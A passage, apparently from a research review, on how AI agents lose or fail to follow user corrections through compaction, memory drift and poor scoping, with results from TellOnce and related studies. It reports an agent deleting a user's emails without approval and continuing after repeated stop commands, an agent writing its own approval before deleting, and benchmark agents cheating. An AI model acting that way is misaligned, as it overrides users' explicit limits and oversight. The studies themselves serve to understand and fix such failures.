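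The approach of He and colleagues would send those cases back to people and ask them for a rule. But they measured disagreement among models, and their experts had already agreed on the labels. If users still disagree, someone has to choose whose correction goes into the shared prompt.

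## Making a model follow the corrections it has been given

A model can have a correction in its context and still not follow it. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested broke nearly half of the preferences they were given, even with the full list available. TellOnce, a system that came out of this work, stores a correction as a rule and, where it can, checks the agent's work against that rule.

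### Access and compliance

Zhou and colleagues started with 32 long transcripts of one user's sessions with coding agents. In these they found 142 cases where the user had corrected something the agent did. They turned 19 of the cases into test tasks with 29 checks, and left the preference being tested out of each task's instructions. The rules and memories came only from the other 123 cases. Six models attempted the tasks in five conditions:

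| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit criteria and checking | 70.1% |

Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, probably scores low in part because it often fails to supply the right correction. In the earlier notation, c₀ is 0.316 and c₁ is 0.55. If a retrieved memory works as well as a written rule, Mem0's score of 42.5 percent means that it supplied the right correction about 47 percent of the time.

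Removing the irrelevant rules did not help, so a cluttered context does not explain the remaining failures, at least with a list this short. Often the agent acknowledged the correction, or repeated it in its plan, and then delivered work that broke the rule. In other cases it put finishing the task ahead of the preference.

The rules in the last condition had clearer criteria, and a checker also applied them, so the diagnostic cannot separate the two effects. It also covers only one person's preferences.

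The same gap appears outside programming. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, gave 16 systems the chat histories of fictional users and tested each of 1,000 preferences twice. For a user with a pollen allergy, they asked directly about seasonal allergies in one test and requested a spring picnic plan without mentioning allergies in the other. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall.

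To find out why, Feng and colleagues took 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, an old model, had recalled a preference through Mem0 but not acted on it. They repeated the task with the original conversation in the context, and then with the preference stated outright. In 30.7 percent of cases the conversation was enough, so the search had missed it. In another 53.0 percent the model needed the explicit statement, and in the remaining 16.2 percent even that did not help.

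When the user had stated the preference directly, as people usually do when they correct a model, missed retrieval was the largest cause of failure, at 48.7 percent. A system that can answer a question about a correction may therefore still fail to retrieve it when it applies, because a request for a picnic plan, for example, doesn't mention the user's allergies.

Choosing the right behavior is also easier than carrying it out. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), an ideal memory raised the share of correctly chosen preference settings from 33 to 96 percent, but the share of replies that carried out the behavior well rose only from 24 to 59 percent.

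### From a correction to a check

TellOnce tries to turn each lasting correction into something a program can test. Suppose a user writes, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The system handles this in six steps:

1. **Detection.** A model looks at each user message for a possible lasting correction. When in doubt, it passes the message on.
2. **Scope.** The model uses the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected, what is still acceptable and where the requirement applies. Here the scope is one project. An instruction such as "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary and does not become a rule. If the scope stays unclear, TellOnce does not create an active rule.
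3. **Reconciliation.** The model compares the correction with the existing rules, and keeps, revises, replaces or adds to them. "Be detailed this time" leaves a standing preference for short answers alone, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. The system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.
4. **Compilation.** The model writes a check that specifies when the rule applies, what evidence the checker needs and what counts as a violation. This check needs the text of the file before and after the edit.
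5. **Validation.** The model writes three to nine examples, some that comply, some that violate the rule and some to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call judges whether the check preserves the user's meaning and labels the examples without seeing the intended labels. TellOnce then runs the check on every example, and activates it only if all the labels and results agree. A failed check can go through up to three rounds of revision.
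6. **Enforcement.** In later tasks, the agent receives the relevant rules as text. The checks run before an action, after a file changes or before the agent delivers its answer. A violation can block the action or send the agent a reason and a request to revise. The agent gets at most three such requests per user message, and can appeal against a judgment once per delivery.

Suppose some code retries a network request once because an old proxy closes idle connections, and a comment gives that reason. An agent that rewords the comment but keeps the reason passes the check. If it keeps the retry but deletes the reason, it fails, and TellOnce can prompt it to restore the explanation. If the system never recorded the original comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't block anything or count as compliance.

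An ordinary program can check a simple rule that applies everywhere, such as a word limit. A rule about the meaning of a comment needs a model to check it. If a rule is clear but no check for it passes validation, the agent still receives the rule as text. TellOnce leaves ambiguous rules inactive, and the agent never receives them.

Many corrections may end up without a check. In a separate test with 31 correctly written rules, TellOnce rightly declined to write checks for 19 because the available evidence could not show whether an agent had followed them. It produced fully validated checks for eight of the other 12, so only about a quarter of the 31 rules had a working check. The share in ordinary use could be quite different.

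### How much checking adds

Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiment on the travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena and on ClawArena, in which agents work through long scenarios as new information arrives. Simulated users with hidden preferences corrected the agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections.

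The table gives the share of responses that violated at least one applicable preference. PGMem followed preferences best among the rival memory systems. The last four columns all use the rules TellOnce learned.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Checks, before final repair | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 36.8% | 34.7% |
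| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 44.1% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 13.8% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six settings, but checking accounts for only part of its lead. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, it beat PGMem by 38.9 points. Giving the agent all of TellOnce's rules as text accounts for 19.0 of those points, so about half of the lead comes from how the system writes down corrections. Selecting the relevant rules added 4.8 points, checks during the work added 13.0, and the final repair added 2.1.

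On ClawArena, reading the relevant rules lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's violation rate by 14.1 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 50.0, compared with having no memory. Checks and repairs then lowered Haiku's rate by another 15.9 points and Luna's by 15.1. On MemoryArena, the agents already followed the written rules fairly well, and checks and repairs together improved results by at most 2.7 points. Checks seem to help most where agents often break rules they have read. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because results varied a lot among the three simulated users. For example, with all rules given as text, Luna's violation rate on ClawArena had a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

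The agents did not get better at the tasks themselves. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 77.4 with no memory and 77.2 with TellOnce. In every setting, TellOnce's task score was within about 1.6 points of the best competing method's.

One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated users, ran TellOnce's checks and graded the final responses. The grader was not told which system had produced each response, but TellOnce had agents revise their work when the same model flagged a violation. Any violation that the model tends to miss would go undetected in both the checks and the grading. An independent grader might find a smaller advantage.

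The simulated users are only partly realistic. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator with records of five real researchers. The simulator made a correction at 95 percent of the points where the researcher had made one, but expressed the same underlying preference only 67 percent of the time.

TellOnce also makes extra model calls to learn, select and check rules, and the researchers did not give the other systems equal computation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the agent another chance to review its work.

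The system was tested little on preferences that change. In 16 cases drawn from real corrections, it chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 it also identified the right existing rule. There was no long trial in which users kept changing their minds.

### Instruction files in real projects

Many programmers already add their corrections to a standing instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files and found that they grow through frequent small additions. About three quarters cover testing, but only 14.8 percent cover security.

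McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a very simple instruction, to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Given this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to roughly 60 to 68 percent of functions on the main test project. It never added the comment without the instruction.

Compliance did not detectably depend on whether the file had 25 lines or 500, where the instruction appeared, or whether a second file contradicted it. This does not support Anthropic's warning that longer files reduce adherence, though the test used one trivial instruction among filler rather than 500 lines of real rules.

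Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by about 5.6 percent on average. This pattern varied by task, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. The sessions were short, typically 14 turns, so a summary is unlikely to have deleted the instruction. The task affected compliance more than any property of the file did. The agent complied in 71.3 percent of functions when it built a new dashboard and 45.1 percent when it reworked an existing sidebar.

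Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check compliance with individual instructions and ran them on code changes that agents had contributed to public projects. The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8 percent, but agents followed 54.4 percent of the instructions every time and 37.3 percent never. Many of the rates for individual instructions rest on little evidence, since half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer.

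The scripts were also unreliable. The process produced an acceptable script for only 62.9 percent of the instructions that had seemed checkable, and in a sample of these scripts, only 71.3 percent tested what the instruction required. The most common mistake was treating an example in the instruction, such as a particular filename, as part of the rule. TellOnce's validation step is meant to catch such errors, but its examples come from the same model that writes the check.

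Voria and colleagues could not tell how often agents would have complied without the file. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* by varying how agents received 823 rules from the contributor guides of 12 open-source projects. When the agents had only links to the guides, they violated 43.1 percent of the applicable rules, and in most runs they never tried to open a guide. Putting the rules in a local file raised compliance by 8.75 points on average. The share of programming problems solved changed by no more than 2 points.

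The file helped most with rules that the models were less likely to follow without it. For one type of agent, compliance with conventions for recording changes rose from 63.4 to 90.1 percent. Compliance with rules about programming style rose only from 84.2 to 85.9 percent, because the models mostly wrote in that style already.

About half of the violations in successful runs happened while the agent was working, for example when it skipped a required test run. A check that looks only at the finished code would miss these.

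### Why following instructions may not solve more tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. On 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file, the developers' file raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points. Files written by a model lowered it by 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 others. Chance could explain all three differences. The model-written files raised costs by 20 percent or more, and the developers' files by up to 19 percent.

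The agents did respond to the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher costs.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found that a context file had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs on 17 tasks, though the study was so small that it could easily have missed even a 30-point effect. Here too, the agents' near misses came from mistakes in designing or writing the code, not from a lack of facts that the file could have supplied.

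The instructions still changed how one agent, Claude, worked. One project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, although this comparison is based on only a few tasks.

A simple formula shows how agents can follow instructions without solving more tasks. Let s₁ be the success rate when the agent follows an instruction and s₀ the rate when it does not. If the instruction affects success only by being followed, then

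change in success = (c₁ − c₀)(s₁ − s₀).

Telling the agent to use uv makes it do so much more often, but this probably has almost no effect on success, because the tests that decide success check whether the code works, not how the agent installed its software. Even a useful instruction may have an effect too small to detect. If an instruction raises compliance from 30 to 70 percent, and following it raises success by 5 percentage points, overall success rises by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment with 138 tasks would usually miss an effect of that size.

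The formula also explains why these findings are compatible with the low compliance in the other studies. Gloaguen and colleagues describe instructions as well followed, but their evidence is mainly that agents used a tool more often when the file named it. This shows that c₁ is higher than c₀ for such instructions, but c₁ could still be well below 1, and agents may not follow every other kind of instruction in the file.

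The files also contained a lot besides corrections. Many gave an overview of the project, which did not help agents find the relevant code faster. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent would not find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. Corrections are often requirements of this kind, because somebody wrote them after the model had done something else.

For many corrections, the number of tasks solved is the wrong measure. A programmer who tells an agent to delete its scratch files wants a clean project, and the code can pass its tests whether or not the agent deletes them.

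When a correction concerns how to solve the task, following it can improve the result. Zhou and colleagues tested this on SWE-Together, a set of coding tasks in which a simulated user answers questions and points out problems. After learning from 60 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with TellOnce scored 68.2 for final quality on new tasks, compared with 62.8 without it. GPT-5.6 Luna improved only from 57.6 to 58.2. On their first attempts at the new tasks, before any user feedback, both models scored less than 2 points higher with TellOnce.

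## How corrections are lost as a conversation or memory grows

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", but OpenClaw began deleting messages anyway. In posts that Willison (2026) quoted, Yue explained that the same request had worked on a small test inbox. Fortune (2026) reported that the test had gone well for weeks. Yue wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction to wait.

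The diagnosis is Yue's own, and it doesn't explain everything. In a follow-up that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue described trying to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files beforehand and possibly missing one. The lost instruction also cannot explain why the agent kept running deletion commands after the messages "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", shown in Yue's screenshot. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

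Compaction is only one way to lose a correction. The conversation can end before anyone saves the correction. A model that maintains a memory can overwrite the correction or merge it into another entry. The correction can also remain, but among so much other text that it no longer affects what the model does.

### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model, and an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the system replaced it with a summary. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

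The researchers brought 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each with five different phrases, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterward. When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

The summary had kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions and lost it in the other 75. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions with the instruction (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 without it (37 percent). In the earlier notation, R is 0.25, c₁ is 0.92 and c₀ is 0.63.

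Agents that had lost the instruction were more than four times as likely to delete something as those that kept it, although most of them still deleted nothing. This comparison is weaker than 100 sessions would suggest, because each summary was used in five sessions and the 25 sessions that kept the instruction came from only five summaries.

In each of the 13 remaining violations, the instruction was in the context but the agent did not follow it. In one, the agent itself wrote something like an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually removed eight messages.

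### How much a summary keeps

For a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as to use metric units or to show a draft before sending it. They added each instruction to the first user message of 150 long histories, 50 each from chat, tool use and research. They then compacted the histories and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each summary still contained the instruction. A person checked a sample of 50 summaries and agreed with every verdict.

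On average, 17 percent of the instructions survived. That figure includes two methods that do not write summaries at all, one of which keeps only the last five turns and so could hardly have kept an instruction from the first. Without those two, the average is about 23 percent, and it conceals very large differences:

| Summarizing model and prompt | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
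| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 0.0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4 mini worked with histories of 220,000 tokens and the other models with 100,000. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, which may explain why it did better on tool use and research. It did worse on chat, where the histories jump between topics.

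Retention was much higher with shorter histories, reaching about 90 percent in the tool-use setting when the history had only 10,000 tokens. The summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens regardless of the history's length, so longer histories were compressed more, by a factor of 182 on average at 100,000 tokens.

An instruction's position also affected whether it survived. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt on tool use, 36 percent of instructions in the first user message survived, compared with 57 percent in the middle one and 80 percent in the last. Halving the history raised survival from the first message to 59 percent and barely changed survival from the last. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival depends on the distance between the instruction and the request to summarize, which comes at the end. If so, corrections made early in a session are at greater risk of being lost,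 even when they are meant to apply throughout.

Users can somewhat improve the odds that an instruction is retained by repeating it or stressing its importance. Repeating it helped up to about 10 repetitions, and the benefit had levelled off after about 30. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24 to 38 percent in one of the better cases.

Artificial instructions inserted into unrelated histories may be unusually easy to lose, so the researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, using records of agents working on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent, because agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked.

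The loss did less harm here than might be expected from the retention figures. One method kept under 1 percent of these constraints, but given two options, the model still chose the compliant one 80 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when the constraint was restored. Many of the constraints evidently required what the model would have done anyway.

### Real sessions and repeated summaries

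Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much higher retention in 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code. Of 269 constraints that users stated before a compaction, 81 percent were still in the next summary, or 75.5 percent when a judge model from another family did the scoring. Retention was probably higher than the 17 percent average for several reasons, including different models, more coherent conversations and lighter compression, but no study has separated their effects.

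The kind of statement the summaries dropped matters more for corrections than the overall rate. They dropped 6 percent of the statements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. Losing a feature request would halt the work or leave a visible gap, while the work can continue without an instruction such as "don't touch the login code".

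The same selectivity can keep the loss from showing up in benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues ran several models from early 2026 on long programming and research tasks and varied how often compaction occurred. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, since the agents could reread their own files. But the summaries lost rules on one benchmark, which forbids copying the original program or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the prompt explicitly told the model to include constraints that should persist.

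Models differed widely in how many of the three rules their summaries left out. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The researchers could not link the missing rules to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

Losses accumulate because each new summary is based on the last. If q₁ is the share of corrections that survive the first compaction, q₂ the share of those that survive the second, and so on, then after n compactions

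R = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) scattered 20 unusual project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, through an 88-turn conversation. Of these, 91 percent remained after one compaction, 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three. The share that survived each compaction was therefore q₁ = 0.91, q₂ = 0.68 and q₃ = 0.74. A test with a single compaction would have greatly underestimated the losses from later ones.

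Zahn and Chana also explain why such losses are hard to notice. When they compressed 2,000 facts about drugs and asked for particular ones, the model either answered correctly or replied that it lacked the information. When a decision was lost, the model gave no such reply and used the default of three retries, which looks reasonable to anyone who has forgotten the original decision.

### From a lost rule to a violation

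Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do after a summary has dropped a rule. In one scenario, company policy forbids emailing outside addresses. After a stretch of ordinary work, the user asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. With the policy in the context, none of the seven models broke a rule in nine such scenarios. After the context was summarized once, they broke rules 30 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent when nobody had stated a rule.

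In 81 of these compacted sessions, three judge models voted on whether the rule had survived. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 sessions where it had survived, but broke it in 40 percent of the 63 where it had not. Chen then had some models act on summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of cases when it used its own summaries and in 53 percent when it used DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93 percent of cases with its own summaries and in 13 percent with GLM's. Each combination had only 15 trials, but differences this large suggest that how well an agent obeys rules after compaction depends heavily on which model wrote the summary.

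Shorter summaries also preserved fewer rules. As Chen cut the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit or a required region for new servers, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing personal data. Models already learn many of the general rules in training, so c₀ is high for these. Corrections usually depart from the model's defaults, so they are more like the organization-specific rules.

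### Crowded out of a long context

Avoiding compaction only partly solves the problem. Zahn and Chana found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up almost any of 7,000 facts in its context when asked directly, even with the window 97.5 percent full. Acting on an instruction that nobody mentions again is harder. Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on six instructions in long, uncompacted histories of tool use, letting it respond freely. It complied 28 percent of the time without the instruction and 73 percent of the time with it in the first message. Compliance was nearly 100 percent when the instruction came at the end, after a compacted history.

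The last condition also had a much shorter context, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from position. The model could follow these instructions, but having them somewhere in 100,000 tokens was not enough to make it follow them.

### Keeping corrections apart from the summary

If summaries drop corrections, a system can store the corrections where the summarizer cannot rewrite them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list. When the system compacted the conversation, it added the list after the summary.

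This preserved 90 percent of the instructions in chat, 94 percent in tool use and 95 percent in research. The main model then chose the compliant option at least 93 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent, close to chance for two options. Telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting instruction raised retention in chat to only 25 percent with one model and 38 percent with another.

The list can still miss corrections, because the small model is instructed to ignore one-off corrections and leave out anything doubtful. If a user says only "no, not that folder", the agent might return to that folder after compaction. The procedure adds instructions and skips duplicates, but it has no step for removing an instruction that the user withdraws. TellOnce's reconciliation step addresses that problem.

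Chen's remedy, called pinning, assumes the rule is already known and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens and did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions with it, compared with 90 percent when the policy was in an ordinary uncompacted context. Putting the rule in the system message, which many frameworks leave out of compaction, worked equally well. Both methods need a rule that someone can state in a sentence or two.

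Zahn and Chana store each fact or decision as a separate record, filed under an exact key made from its subject and the relation it describes. Summarizing the conversation doesn't change these records, and in their tests the store returned every project decision. But the system has to look up the right key, and when users phrased a question in an unusual way, it missed the record 20 percent of the time. A stored rule, such as a ban on a certain database, also helps only if the agent looks it up before choosing a database, whereas a pinned rule is always in the context. A keyed store therefore suits a large number of specific facts, while a short list of rules that apply throughout is better pinned.

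### Loss inside a long-lived memory

Saving a correction protects it from the end of the conversation. After that, its survival depends on how the memory changes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed ten memory systems through 50 simulated sessions in which users mentioned budgets, diets, project decisions and similar facts, some of which later changed. The table shows six of the systems, all using GPT-6 Luna:

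| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over all past conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Regularly consolidated notes | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

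Systems that keep everything often return the old version of a fact that has changed. The summary and the consolidated notes mostly give the current version, but they lose many facts that never changed. So a system that keeps everything may return the statement a user corrected, and a model that rewrites its notes about something else may delete the correction.

The notes that the model managed itself did well on all three measures only when the model was capable. With the old GPT-4o mini, they lost 76 percent of the facts. When GPT-6 Luna was replaced at session 30, they lost a further 18 percent of the stored facts by session 50, so a routine change of model can erase corrections that had been kept for months. Newer models also don't always preserve more facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88 percent of the facts in the consolidated notes, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, lost 30 percent.

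**Rewriting.** Repeated rewriting can also make a lesson worse without deleting it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote all the lessons in one pass, but its accuracy fell to about 53 percent by the tenth round when it revised its notes after each puzzle. The solutions were the same, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop. The model had merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and left out when a lesson applied. In the same way, a correction that held for one kind of file could become a rule for all files.

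Stronger models showed the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory. With full control over its own memory, it peaked at 80 percent, then fell to 68 percent after 400 steps. Keeping the original records alongside the lessons is a partial safeguard, but the records keep growing and the system has to search them.

**Stale entries.** A new correction does not automatically replace an old one. *TEPA* (2026) describes a memory system built to revoke outdated preferences, and includes a test in which users reverse their earlier preferences. After a full reversal, an agent whose memory only added entries succeeded 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for an agent with no memory. The new feedback was enough to work from, but the first agent's old entries still matched each request and led it back to the outdated preferences.

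In a case from *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, a user has moved from Seattle to Austin. The agent can state the new city when asked. But when the user asks for neighborhood resources in terms that still assume Seattle, the search ranks the old entry first and the best entry about Austin tenth, so the answer opens with advice about Seattle. Similarity search doesn't account for which entry is current. It can also fail to distinguish entries that differ only in a number. On a set of near-identical documents, Zahn and Chana found that it ranked the right one first only 20 percent of the time.

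**Revisions that do not spread.** Sometimes a correction replaces the right entry but leaves others that depended on it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) covers these implicit conflicts, in which a new entry makes an older one invalid without mentioning it. Suppose a project's deadline moves. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) notes that the memory system Mem0 would overwrite or delete the old date, leaving no record of it. Zep, another memory system, keeps the old date and marks it as no longer valid, but does not check whether the meetings and assignments planned around it still make sense. A user who corrects the deadline may therefore have to notice that the agent is still working from the old plan, then correct each meeting and assignment too.

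## How far a correction reaches beyond the original case

A correction can reach too few cases or too many. An agent may update a deadline but keep the meetings planned around the old one. An assistant asked for shorter emails to one person may shorten everything. Both errors depend on how far the user meant the correction to apply, and users often don't say.

### Scoring the two errors

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Keep emails to my manager short." The assistant misses a case if it ignores the correction where it applies, and overreaches if the correction changes its behavior elsewhere. In the invented results below, a tester ran each of four requests ten times without the correction and ten times with it, and counted any reply under 80 words as short.

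| Case | Request | Should it be short? | Short without the correction | Short with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Write to my boss that the report will be late." | Yes | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Implied case | "Email Dana that the launch has slipped." (Dana is the manager.) | Yes | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Near miss | "Email the building manager a list of everything the leak damaged." | No | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
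| Unrelated case | "Explain how vaccines work." | No | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Inside the scope, 15 of the assistant's 20 emails were short, so it missed 25 percent of the cases. Outside the scope, 6 of 20 replies were short, but 2 were short without the correction, so the overreach is 4 in 20, or 20 percent. All of the overreach comes from the near miss, where the rate is 40 percent. Adding more vaccine questions would lower the overall rate toward zero without improving the assistant, so a tester should report near misses separately.

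How far a correction reaches depends on how the system stores it. An entry in a correction memory applies to any request the similarity search matches to it. In this example, the search might match the request about the building manager more closely than the one about Dana. The reach of a written rule depends on how the model interprets its wording and conditions, which is why TellOnce works out the scope before it writes a rule. The reach of an optimized prompt depends on which failures the optimizer used.

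### Language patches and their gate

In 2022, language models often misapplied corrections placed in their input. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) therefore separated deciding whether a correction applies from applying it. Each correction, or patch, had the form "if condition c, then consequence q", such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

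For an input x, a trained gate estimates the probability g(x, c) that the condition holds. A second component, the interpreter, computes the output I(x, q) that takes the consequence into account. The system then returns the mixture

g(x, c) I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) f(x),

where f(x) is the model's uncorrected output. If g is near zero, the patch changes almost nothing. With several patches, the system uses the one with the highest g. The researchers trained the gate and the interpreter once, on artificial examples, and developers could then add or delete patches without further training.

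The main task was to label reviews as positive or negative. Some restaurant reviews praised the food but not the service, or the reverse, and patches told the model which of the two should decide the label. The patched model gave the intended label 79.6 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent when the researchers put the patch in the input instead. Where the patch did not apply, the patched model left 99.4 percent of the labels unchanged. Another test used words that can be slang, such as "bomb", in their ordinary sense, as in police finding a bomb at a restaurant. Putting the patches in the input lowered accuracy on these sentences from 100 to 70.1 percent, while the patched model stayed at 100.

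The gate did worse at a second task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married. Six of the seven patches lowered the score when used alone, because the gate applied them to the wrong sentences. Using all seven together raised it from 65.5 to 72.9, because the gate was better at ranking patches than at judging whether a given patch applied. But in about 28 percent of the cases where patching turned a wrong answer into a right one, the chosen patch did not apply.

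Newer models can read a condition as ordinary text, so most of the later systems described here have no separately trained gate. COUNTERMEM's results on look-alike tasks showed that the conditions still matter.

### Verbal feedback applied too widely

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured how broadly models apply one sentence of feedback placed in the prompt. They used 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for only some requests. One was to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. It was meant to apply to a request to write a queue in Python, but not to the related question of whether Python or Julia was more popular for language processing, or to the unrelated question of when the Haitian Revolution began.

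Each answer received a score from −1 to 1 for how much better it followed the feedback than the original model's answer did. S_in is the average score inside the scope. S_out is the average size of the change outside it, ignoring the sign. The combined score is

S = (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2.

The researchers gave Mistral 7B, a small model, the feedback along with an instruction to apply it only where relevant. S_in, which measures the benefit where the feedback applied, was 0.68, and S_out, which measures the damage where it did not, was 0.50. The combined score was 0.59, only slightly better than the roughly 0.50 that a model ignoring the feedback would have scored. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback applied halved S_out to 0.25, but S_in fell to 0.40 and the combined score barely changed, at 0.58. The researchers' own method, fine-tuning the model on examples of where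 the feedback did and did not apply, raised the combined score to 0.71.

Stronger models have the same problem, but a good instruction now does much more to fix it. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models the stored profiles of ten fictional users, each with five preferences about things like tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages for these users to recipients such as a tax agent or a loan officer. Three annotators judged which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. This makes the scoring more reliable but leaves out the disputed cases, where scope is hardest to judge.

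| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable, with instruction to be selective | Unsuitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

One model in the study opened a loan application by greeting the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". Every model could list the stored preferences when asked, so forgetting does not explain the errors. Newer models have since replaced all four.

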